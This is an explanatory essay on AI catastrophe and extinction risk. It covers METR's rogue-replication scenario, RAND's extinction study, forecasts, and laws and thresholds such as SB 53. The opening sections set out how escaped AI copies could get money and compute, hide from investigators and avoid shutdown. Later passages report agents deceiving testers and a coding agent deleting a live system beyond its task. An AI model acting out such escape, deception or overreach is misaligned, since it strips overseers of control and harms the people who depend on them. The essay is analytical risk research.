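These incidents were fairly easy to end because the agents ran on computers that the testers could switch off. A developer could not do this if its model's weights were on other people's computers. Anthropic found no case in which Claude copied itself out, and AISI found no agent that tried to break out of the secure environment around its test.

In 2024 METR described a "rogue replication" threat model of what might happen if an agent escaped human control. Agents would obtain a model's weights, earn or steal money, rent or buy computers, and use them to run more copies while avoiding the authorities. METR found no decisive barrier to the population of agents growing to the equivalent of thousands or millions of human workers. It estimated that agents could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year by capturing 5 percent of one common kind of email fraud.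 After consulting experts, it concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of their computers.

At that rate, the copies could steal more than a billion dollars within a few years, so they could cause severe harm without being able to take over the world. When METR wrote this, the main doubt was whether any AI could complete all the steps. Models have improved a lot since then, and anyone can now download the weights of fairly capable ones, so agents would not have to steal weights.

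Some people have since argued that agents can escape even without a model's weights. An agent could copy the files that hold its instructions and memories to another computer, open a new account with the company that runs the model, and keep running. This seems easier than stealing weights, but the company can still close the account, and withdrawing the model would stop every agent that relies on it. An agent could avoid this by switching to a freely downloadable model, though its aims might change.

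Whether people could stop freely running copies depends on how fast they could find and shut them down. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and each week they create 20 percent more. If investigators shut down 30 percent of the number present at the start of each week, the total falls by 10 percent a week, and about four copies remain after a year. If investigators shut down only 10 percent, the total grows by 10 percent a week and reaches about 142,000 after a year.

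The last few copies of an AI system could be very hard to find. The Conficker worm appeared in 2008, after Microsoft had released an update that protected against it, and it was still on more than a million computers at the end of 2011. A capable AI model is easier to find in some ways because it needs powerful chips and a lot of electricity. But unlike a worm, it could detect that people were looking for it and change its behaviour in response.

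In a 2025 RAND paper, Michael Vermeer considered drastic ways to stop an AI that had spread around the world, such as shutting down the internet or using nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics. He found that these measures might not work and could do enormous damage themselves. Used against a limited system, they could easily do more harm than the system would, since losing the internet for a month would probably cost far more than years of fraud.

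Defenders may gain an advantage over time if the copies can't improve themselves. The length of task that the best models can complete is growing about tenfold a year, at the current rate measured by METR. Copies that escaped today would therefore soon face investigators with much better AI. The copies could try to keep up by switching to newer models as companies published them, but they would have to trust that those models shared their aims.

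## How much harder extinction is than mass killing

Escaped copies of an AI could steal billions of dollars and, in a much worse case, might help kill millions of people. Killing everyone is a far bigger task. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a disaster that killed 10 million would kill about one in 820.

Michael Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, Lathrop and Moon, studied the gap between mass killing and extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and then tried to disprove this. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A collapse of civilisation that left survivors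 did not count as extinction.

They looked at nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet, and found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) points out that part of this finding applies only "at present", because it relies on strict safeguards around launch decisions. Governments could weaken those safeguards by giving AI a role in the decisions. Even if an AI launched all the more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer expects some people would survive. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

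*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites one model in which a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, largely through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. Another team predicts much less smoke. Even under the worse estimate, about three billion people could survive.

A Lancet commission is less confident than RAND. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* reports that in October 2026 the commission listed 17 major threats to health and said that two of them, nuclear war and the misuse of AI, have "extinction potential" this century. The commission argues that a nuclear famine would affect every region of the world. That is a good reason to expect a global catastrophe, but a famine can affect every region without killing everyone.

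RAND could not rule out extinction by engineered disease. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave about 820,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disaster would have to kill about 99.99994 percent to leave fewer than 5,000. Vermeer thinks engineered diseases might in principle come close to total lethality, but communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the AI would then need another way to reach them.

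Deliberately heating the planet came closest to disproving RAND's hypothesis. Vermeer thinks humanity could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. RAND called this "a true extinction threat", according to The Sociable's *RAND Wargames To See If AI Could Wipe Out Humanity*, but said it was unclear how AI would help cause it.

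### Four conditions for extinction

RAND concluded that an AI would have to meet four conditions to wipe out humanity:

- It has the objective of causing extinction.
- It controls the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants.
- It can persuade or deceive people into helping, and can avoid detection for long enough to succeed.
- It can keep operating without people to maintain it.

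Vermeer argues that an AI must meet all of these requirements to cause extinction. Some limited systems already meet some of them. Agents have deceived people during tests, and companies can give even a crude program control of important equipment. A malicious person could supply the objective.

The need for maintenance is a much bigger obstacle. RAND expects the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down after enough people had died. An attack by today's AI would therefore tend to disable the AI itself while many people were still alive, and a human accomplice couldn't single-handedly keep power stations and chip factories running.

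Extinction may not require all four conditions, though. Heat-trapping gases would keep warming the planet after the AI that arranged their production stopped working. The Sociable's account of what AI would need for that scenario includes large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the objective of extinction, but not the ability to survive without people. An AI that depended on human maintainers might therefore be able to cause extinction this way. It would still have to hide a huge industrial project from international monitors, which would be hard for a limited system.

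Researchers also disagree about whether an AI would have to aim for extinction to cause it. RAND judged that none of its scenarios could happen by accident. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, by contrast, describe a highly capable AI that alters the Earth's environment for some other purpose and is indifferent to whether people survive. Such an AI could cause extinction without intending to kill anyone, though it would need enormous power over the physical world.

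Critics also ask why an advanced AI would use only three methods that people had already thought of. This is a fair objection to treating the study as proof of safety, since examining known methods can't rule out unknown ones. The objection is weaker for limited systems, which are less likely to invent a way of killing everyone that no human expert has considered.

### Why the last survivors are the hardest to kill

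People can stop a disaster before it starts, contain it before it becomes global, or survive it even if it does. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, call these layers of defence prevention, response and resilience. They express the chance of extinction from a particular threat as a product:

Chance of extinction = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe then kills everyone or eventually leads to extinction by preventing a long-term recovery. If *c* is 20 percent, *g* is 10 percent and *e* is 1 percent, the chance of a global catastrophe is 2 percent and the chance of extinction is 0.02 percent, so a global catastrophe is 100 times as likely as extinction. Changing *c* or *g* would not change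 that ratio, which depends only on *e*.

*e* is probably small for most threats. A disaster tends to reach people in crowded, well-connected places first, often by surprise. The last survivors are more likely to live on remote islands, serve on submarines or have large stores of food, and they have had time to prepare.

The 1918 influenza pandemic shows how much a warning can help. American Samoa closed itself to infected ships and recorded no deaths from the disease. Nearby Western Samoa let a ship with sick passengers dock, and about a fifth of the population died. But remoteness is little help once a disease gets in. In the Alaskan village of Brevig Mission, influenza killed 72 of about 80 people in five days.

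A disaster can get past these protections in several ways. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider threats that are present everywhere, that people carry with them (such as a disease with a long incubation period), or that come from someone who deliberately hunts survivors. A disaster that kills nobody directly in the most remote places could still leave the survivors unable to grow food.

Deliberately heating the planet is dangerous because it affects everyone, so an attacker doesn't have to find people to harm them. The danger from an intelligent opponent is that it can anticipate where people will hide and how they plan to survive, which a limited system would probably do badly. A limited system could help start a catastrophe, for example by raising a false alarm that led to nuclear war, but whether humans went extinct would then depend on how badly the war damaged the climate and on what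 the survivors did.

*No Place to Hide?*, a review of how different regions would cope with nuclear war, pandemics, large cyberattacks and several other disasters, found no place resilient to all of them. Australia did well in the widest range of scenarios, though it would still need trade and international cooperation. Isolation helps keep out a disease, but it makes spare parts and medicine harder to get.

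Disasters can also occur together. RAND notes that a disease would not have to be as lethal to cause extinction if another catastrophe struck the survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins agree that combined threats are more dangerous than single ones, but still consider extinction "a very high bar" for several threats at once.

### Whether the survivors would recover

Survivors might die out later or never rebuild. The table shows how long the population would take to return to 8.2 billion if it grew by 1 percent a year, which is close to its recent rate.

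| Share of people killed | Survivors | Years to regain today's population |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 billion | 70 |
| 90% | 820 million | 230 |
| 99% | 82 million | 460 |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | 930 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 | 1,390 |

The real times could be much longer, because populations without modern farming and medicine have usually grown far more slowly. The survivors in the lower rows would also be scattered, and some groups might be too small to last.

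Survivors would have to avoid another disaster while they recovered. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that natural threats have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any given year, which comes to at most about 0.1 percent over 930 years. The estimate is based on how long humans and their close relatives have survived, mostly in small groups without farming, so it may suit a much-reduced population fairly well. But it leaves out dangers those groups never faced, such as a laboratory-made disease that kept circulating or weapons left over from a war.

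Rebuilding an industrial society is a different problem from avoiding extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat the chance that a collapse would be permanent as an important open question. If that chance is high, a catastrophe that leaves hundreds of millions of people alive could still be existential.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulated civilisations over 1,000 years. In one scenario, the number of collapses depended on how much of its resources a civilisation regained after each one. A civilisation that regained 15 percent or less soon used up what it had, and so went through three cycles of collapse and recovery. One that regained 60 percent went through only one. The researchers had to assume those percentages, and nobody knows the real one, so models can't yet predict how often a real civilisation would collapse.

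*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki) separates a catastrophe's immediate damage from its effect on humanity's future. To avoid an existential outcome, people must survive, keep or regain the ability to sustain a civilisation, and keep or regain real influence over its direction. Permanent failure at any one of these would be existential, even if people succeeded at the others.

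Two disasters with the same death toll can differ greatly in severity. Suppose each kills a billion people, but one leaves farms, power stations and trained engineers mostly unharmed while the other destroys most of them. The second is much more likely to cause permanent harm. Even if AI caused neither disaster, a long failure of the data centres would make recovery harder if farms and power companies had come to depend on AI and had stopped training people to work without it.

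Sienicki and Sienicki express the chance of an existential outcome through catastrophe as the chance of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance of not recovering from it. They add a separate term for gradual disempowerment, which might involve no catastrophe. They also warn that better prevention can make the chance of recovery look worse. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening and a 5 percent chance of being permanent, which makes the existential risk 0.5 percent. If new safeguards prevented half of all catastrophes, but only ones that people would have recovered from, 10 percent of the remaining catastrophes would be permanent, but the existential risk would still be 0.5 percent.

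In that example, someone could greatly reduce the risk of severe harm without reducing existential risk. Other measures would reduce both. Vermeer recommends cutting the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving disease surveillance, whether or not the threat comes from AI.

### Conquest with few deaths

Some critics who work on existential risk think RAND asked the wrong question. They argue that conquerors rarely kill everyone because they only need to show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless. On May 14, 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of about nine million people, surrendered within a day. An AI that gained control of humanity in this way could then take as long as it needed to kill everyone.

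The critics are right that RAND's finding is little comfort to anyone who mainly fears a takeover.

The number of deaths is a poor measure of how much power a conqueror needs. The Dutch surrendered to Germany in 1940 because a large army was already in the country and could do much more damage. They had been fighting for four days and had lost more than 2,000 soldiers in the campaign. German tanks had reached Rotterdam, the government had fled to London, and Germany was threatening to bomb Utrecht next.

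Germany bombed Britain but was unable to get an army across the Channel. Its air raids killed about 43,000 civilians in 1940 and 1941, about seven times as large a share of the population as in the Netherlands, yet Britain kept fighting.

To force a surrender like the Dutch one, an AI would need a threat it could keep carrying out and a way to enforce its orders afterwards. A limited system might be able to shut down a country's power grid once, but if engineers could restore the power and disconnect the system, the government would have little reason to surrender. After the Dutch surrender, Germany could punish people who disobeyed, using soldiers, police and Dutch officials who stayed in their jobs.

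The critics suggest that an AI could steal money to hire people, or spread falsehoods so convincing that few people would resist. Both would help, but hired people can change sides when they learn who employs them or when the police offer them a better deal. An AI that could keep enough people loyal, in enough countries, to hold power indefinitely would by definition be capable of takeover. The Rotterdam example therefore supports the view that a takeover could kill few people, but not that a limited system could carry one out.

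A government would be much better placed, because it already has an army and a police force. It could use limited AI to watch its citizens and direct its weapons. But other countries can still end a government's control, as they did when they defeated Germany and ended the German occupation after five years. To rule all of humanity permanently, a government would have to defeat or control every rival that might defeat it.

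During the European conquest of the Americas, indigenous peoples suffered mass death and lost power. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that epidemics killed 90 percent of the indigenous population. Millions of their descendants are alive today, but indigenous peoples lost control of most of their land. The diseases spread without anyone planning it, while the conquest required organised outsiders who were much more resistant to those diseases. After a worldwide pandemic, there would be no comparable outsiders unless a state or a capable AI had kept its power.

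### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, asked superforecasters and experts in AI, nuclear war, biology and other fields to estimate the likelihood of catastrophe and human extinction before 2100. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, which would now be about 820 million people, and extinction as a fall in the population to fewer than 5,000.

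According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a 6 percent chance of extinction from any cause. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The table's last column divides the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe, which gives a rough estimate of *e* in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula.

| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
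|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear war | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered disease | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Engineered disease | Experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |

The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was nearly six times as likely as extinction by AI, and the experts thought it was four times as likely. The two groups disagreed much more about how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe at all. Months of debate, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did little to bring their estimates closer.

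Superforecasters thought a catastrophe caused by AI was about ten times as likely to end in extinction as one caused by nuclear war. The most likely explanation is that many of them imagined AI as an opponent that would keep attacking survivors, whereas the deliberate attacks in a nuclear war end once people stop launching weapons. If so, the AI rows mostly describe systems capable of takeover. For a limited system that helped start a nuclear war or a pandemic, the rows for those disasters are a better guide.

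Superforecasters and experts disagree most in those rows about how often a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The superforecasters' figures imply that about one in 80 engineered-disease catastrophes would cause extinction, while the experts' figures imply one in three. The difference greatly affects how much to worry about AI that helps people make biological weapons. If the experts are right, preventing such a catastrophe is also one of the best ways to prevent extinction.

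The ratios are rough, because dividing one median by another doesn't necessarily give a typical forecaster's ratio. They also start at 820 million deaths, while severe harm starts far lower, so the gap between severe harm and extinction must be larger than the table shows.

Later estimates of extinction risk differ just as widely. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that by March 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave an average 5 percent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points. The AI figure matches the estimate from the tournament's AI experts and is about eight times the superforecasters'. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite, 38 to 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or an equally bad outcome, depending on how the question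 was worded. Because the questions included outcomes that people could survive, the answers can't be compared directly with the tournament's.

There are no past human extinctions to check these forecasts against, but some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts have already proved wrong. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, while the median superforecaster had expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve, which is a reason to expect dangerous capabilities sooner than they expected. Their error is much weaker evidence about how many people would survive a catastrophe, because that also depends on food, distance and disease.

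## How laws and company policies grade harm and capability

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to decide which systems to regulate while forecasters still disagree. Each rule relies on a threat model, which can start from a harm, an ability, an amount of computing power or a place of use. That starting point determines which systems the rule covers, as three invented examples show.

| System | Covered by a rule about large amounts of computing? | Covered by a rule about helping to make weapons? | Covered by a rule about essential services? |
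|---|---|---|---|
| A huge model that can only write poetry | Yes | No | No |
| A small model that designs viruses | No | Yes | No |
| A simple program that runs a power grid | No | No | Yes |

A rule about harm should ideally cover the virus designer and the grid program but not the poet. Nobody can measure harm before it happens, so someone has to predict what each system might lead to. Computing power is much easier to measure, because a developer knows how much it used before anyone tests the model.

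*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes two threat models, one based on what an agent can do and the other on where it is used. In the first, an agent escapes and acquires money and computers, which today's systems have not fully shown they can do. In the second, an institution installs an agent for ordinary work and the agent goes beyond its intended role, which requires no new ability. In December 2025, for example, an Amazon Web Services coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug chose to delete and rebuild the whole live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues therefore want to prioritize monitoring agents inside institutions.

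### Three sets of legal rules

California's SB 53 was the first US state law specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the amount of harm and uses computing power to decide which models it covers. *California SB 53 September 2025* (ETO AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

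The harm must come from a single incident in which an AI system does one of four things. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* lists these as helping to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack, doing something that would be a crime if a human did it, and evading the control of its developer or user.

A model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, which are basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The heaviest duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, developers that meet only the computing test have lighter duties.

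New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely.

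The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which requires them to assess the risks of weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The code requires a systemic risk to have a significant impact on the EU market and to be able to spread widely, but it doesn't set a minimum number of deaths. Stix and colleagues infer that the code's loose definition of loss of control was probably not meant to cover minor failures, such as an agent that buys something without permission.

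None of these laws has a separate category for extinction. Under SB 53, an AI-assisted attack that might kill 51 people and one that might kill everyone are both catastrophic risks. A model can therefore count as dangerous under the law even if it is far from capable of takeover.

### The companies' thresholds

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or law requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some developers specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, and test their models for those abilities.

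The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" capability if it could strengthen existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" capability if it could create new ones. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. Its approach to models that might undermine human control is more exploratory. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and another for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research.

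| Rule | What brings a model or developer under it | How much harm it is about |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, or certain distilled models | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion |
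| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Significant impact on the EU market |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Ability in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or AI research | "Severe" harm, with no figure |
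| Anthropic, 2026 | Ability in chemical and biological weapons or AI research | "Catastrophic potential" for weapons, with no figure |

OpenAI's dollar threshold is at least a hundred times California's. If an AI model had caused the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people and cost about $20 billion, the harm would have been well above California's threshold but below OpenAI's. A company could follow its own policy and still pay little attention to disasters of that size.

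*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* sets a much higher bar for catastrophe, giving several million deaths as an example. It treats a dangerous ability as a hazard, meaning a possible source of harm, because the same knowledge of biology can help someone develop a medicine or a weapon. Companies therefore have good reason to test abilities, but these tests alone can't show how likely the harm is, because that also depends on who uses the model and what they can get hold of.

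It can also be hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought in November 2026 that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for accelerating AI research. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

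### Capable models that need less computing

Limits on computing power work only if dangerous models need a lot of it. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Kaplan as adding that many used considerably fewer. The 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. California's SB 53 also counts that stage, so most of those models fall below its threshold.

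Someone replying to backslashN pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the law's threshold. If so, Anthropic would remain a frontier developer under the law, but the duties that apply to each frontier model would not cover its smaller models.

A large model can stay below the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each word fragment the model learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion fragments would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) operations, or 9 × 10²⁵. If better methods cut the computing needed for the same ability by two thirds each year, an equally capable model would need only about 10²⁵ operations two years later.

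When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute an acceptable starting point that might miss some powerful models. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish now argues that relying on this threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently.

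In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but only for developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The financial conditions protect small companies from paperwork. In an earlier proposal, Anthropic had argued that smaller developers' models posed little risk of catastrophe. That argument gets weaker as training becomes more efficient, since a small company might eventually afford to train a dangerous model. Anthropic accepts in the June framework that regulators may later need a threshold based on capability.

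OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes another measure, pretraining loss, which is a model's error in predicting text before reinforcement learning. Under this proposal, companies could agree not to go below a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on a general index of ability, while o3 had a higher loss of 0.902 but scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the less capable model.

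A limit on loss might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that freely downloadable reasoning models with the same loss improved about half as fast as the best ones. If that also held for the leading companies' models, the limit could at most halve the pace. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models and of whether they can evade monitoring.

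None of these substitutes measures what a model has access to. A company could put a model in control of a water supply the day after the model passed every test, and neither its training compute nor its loss would change.

### Systems outside the rules

Many of the limited systems in the earlier cases would fall outside these rules. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for systemic risk cover only models built for a wide range of tasks, so they exclude a narrow model that designs proteins or toxic molecules, however dangerous it is. Such models also tend to be small. The largest version of Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute and its partners, took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a fiftieth of SB 53's threshold.

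Governments can write rules for specialized AI models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Ordinary software is outside the rules too. The EU's AI Act regulates AI by where it is used, and its list of high-risk uses includes managing critical infrastructure and deciding who gets public benefits. But it isn't meant to cover programs that only follow rules people wrote. Robodebt's averaging of incomes and the 737 MAX's flight-control software probably wouldn't count as AI.

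Such software is still subject to other laws. Aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX without an AI law, and a court case stopped Robodebt. The gap matters most where no other regulator has the authority or expertise to step in, and military AI is the clearest example. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activities of the federal government, so drones that choose their own targets are largely outside both.

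SB 53's single-incident rule also excludes slow harm. If a faulty medical assistant contributed to ten deaths in each of 1,000 hospitals, 10,000 people would die without any one incident reaching the threshold. Gradual disempowerment might never produce an incident to report.

Bollinger and colleagues conclude that current governance frameworks are not designed for loss of control. Risk-based regulation assumes people can foresee the harm, while regulation that improves through experience assumes they can recover from it. Limited systems fit the second assumption better, which is an argument for reporting their failures even when the damage is small.

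### Putting disasters on one scale

In November 2025, Stix and colleagues tried to compare the harms that researchers associate with loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were detailed enough to estimate the harm. Four of those ended in human extinction. The other eight were two infrastructure failures, two engineered pandemics, a major war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

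These numbers reflect what people write about, not what is likely to happen. Extinction may be overrepresented because it is easy to define, whereas estimating the cost of a pandemic requires assumptions about how many people it kills, where and for how long. Stix and colleagues found existing estimates for half of the 12 scenarios and made rough calculations for the others.

They then converted each cost into a score:

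Score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

In the formula, 5.5 × 10¹⁴ is $550 trillion, the top of the scale. An event that costs one dollar scores 0, and each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The table also applies the formula to some events from earlier cases.

| Event | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An accident costing $1 million | $1 million | 41 |
| Knight Capital's trading failure | $460 million | 59 |
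| Stix and colleagues' threshold for loss of control | $1.4 billion | 62 |
| CrowdStrike update | $5.4 billion | 66 |
| NotPetya | $10 billion | 68 |
| Cheapest of the 12 scenarios | $30 billion | 71 |
| Bostrom and Ćirković's benchmark for a global catastrophe | $10 trillion | 88 |
| An event half as costly as extinction | $275 trillion | 98 |
| Extinction | $550 trillion | 100 |

The logarithmic scale fits all 12 scenarios on one graph, but the scores are easy to misread. Extinction scores 100 and an event at the threshold scores 62, although extinction costs about 390,000 times as much. An accident costing a million dollars scores almost half as high as extinction.

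The threshold is partly a matter of choice. The 2011 US government assessment behind it used $1 billion for cyberattacks on data but $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. The lower figure would score 54 before any adjustment for inflation. Using it would not affect any of the 12 scenarios, but it would move several real software failures closer to the threshold or over it.

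Measuring harm in dollars also leaves out much of what people care about. The scale's maximum of $550 trillion is about $67,000 for each of the 8.2 billion people alive. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, the loss from killing everyone alive would be nearly 200 times the scale's maximum, without counting anyone who might have been born later.

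Economic losses are also smaller when the victims are poor, so a famine that killed a million people in a poor country could score lower than a blackout that killed few people in a rich one. The $6.3 billion theft from Binance in October 2026 and the $5.4 billion CrowdStrike failure both score 66, though the theft mostly moved money between owners, while the failure stopped airlines and hospitals from working.

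Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and suggest that researchers could instead score how badly each person's health or wellbeing has suffered. That would fix the problem of measuring harm to poor victims, but researchers would still need a separate measure of whether people could recover.

### Whether work on smaller disasters helps prevent extinction

People who agree on all these measurements can still disagree about what to do first. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* cites one paper that recommends making catastrophes from superintelligence a major research priority, and another that argues resources should go first to "peripheral systems and savant software" instead of to hypothetical superintelligence.

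One reason to work on preventing bounded disasters is that some of them, such as an engineered pandemic or a war, might become existential. Anthropic's framework recommends disease surveillance, stockpiles and stronger infrastructure, which would make attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, wherever the attacker's abilities came from. These measures take years to put in place, so governments can't wait until they know whether the attacker will be a terrorist or a misaligned AI.

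Smaller incidents can also draw attention to larger risks. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how the Hugging Face incident brought together AI safety groups and people already angry about data centres. The hosts discuss why the incident caught the public's attention when years of talk about extinction had not.

Attention may be less limited than people fear. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI did not make people less worried about its immediate harms. However, they didn't test whether focusing on immediate harms distracts people from existential risk, and they measured public concern rather than budgets or expert time, which are harder to increase.

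People who mainly fear takeover think that work on bounded disasters would leave most of the danger in place. A researcher who spends a year making hospital software more reliable can't spend that year studying whether models hide their aims. A government that has passed a law against AI-assisted terrorism may believe it has dealt with AI risk. And if people learn to contain weak systems, companies may feel safer building much more capable ones, which the same methods could fail to contain.

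Much of the dispute depends on how extinction would come about. Suppose the total chance of extinction is 1 percent, and a government can pay for only one of two programmes. The first would halve the risk from pandemics and other disasters that grow, and the second would cut the risk from takeover by a tenth. If growing disasters account for 0.2 percentage points of the total and takeover for the rest, the first programme removes 0.1 points and the second removes 0.08, so they reduce the risk of extinction almost equally. If growing disasters account for only 0.05 points, the first removes 0.025 and the second 0.095. The first programme would also save many people from disasters that would not have caused extinction, which matters a great deal to anyone who cares mainly about people alive today.

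Some safeguards apply both to limited models and to those capable of takeover. Anthropic argues in its framework that a model isn't safe if it can be stolen or secretly copied, and recommends protecting weights against both outsiders and insiders. Good security would keep a limited model away from terrorists. Such security would also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself onto computers its developer can't switch off, though a system capable of takeover might get past it.

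Some safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm but not the risk of extinction. For example, making the 737 MAX's software compare two sensors was worthwhile because it made another fatal crash less likely.
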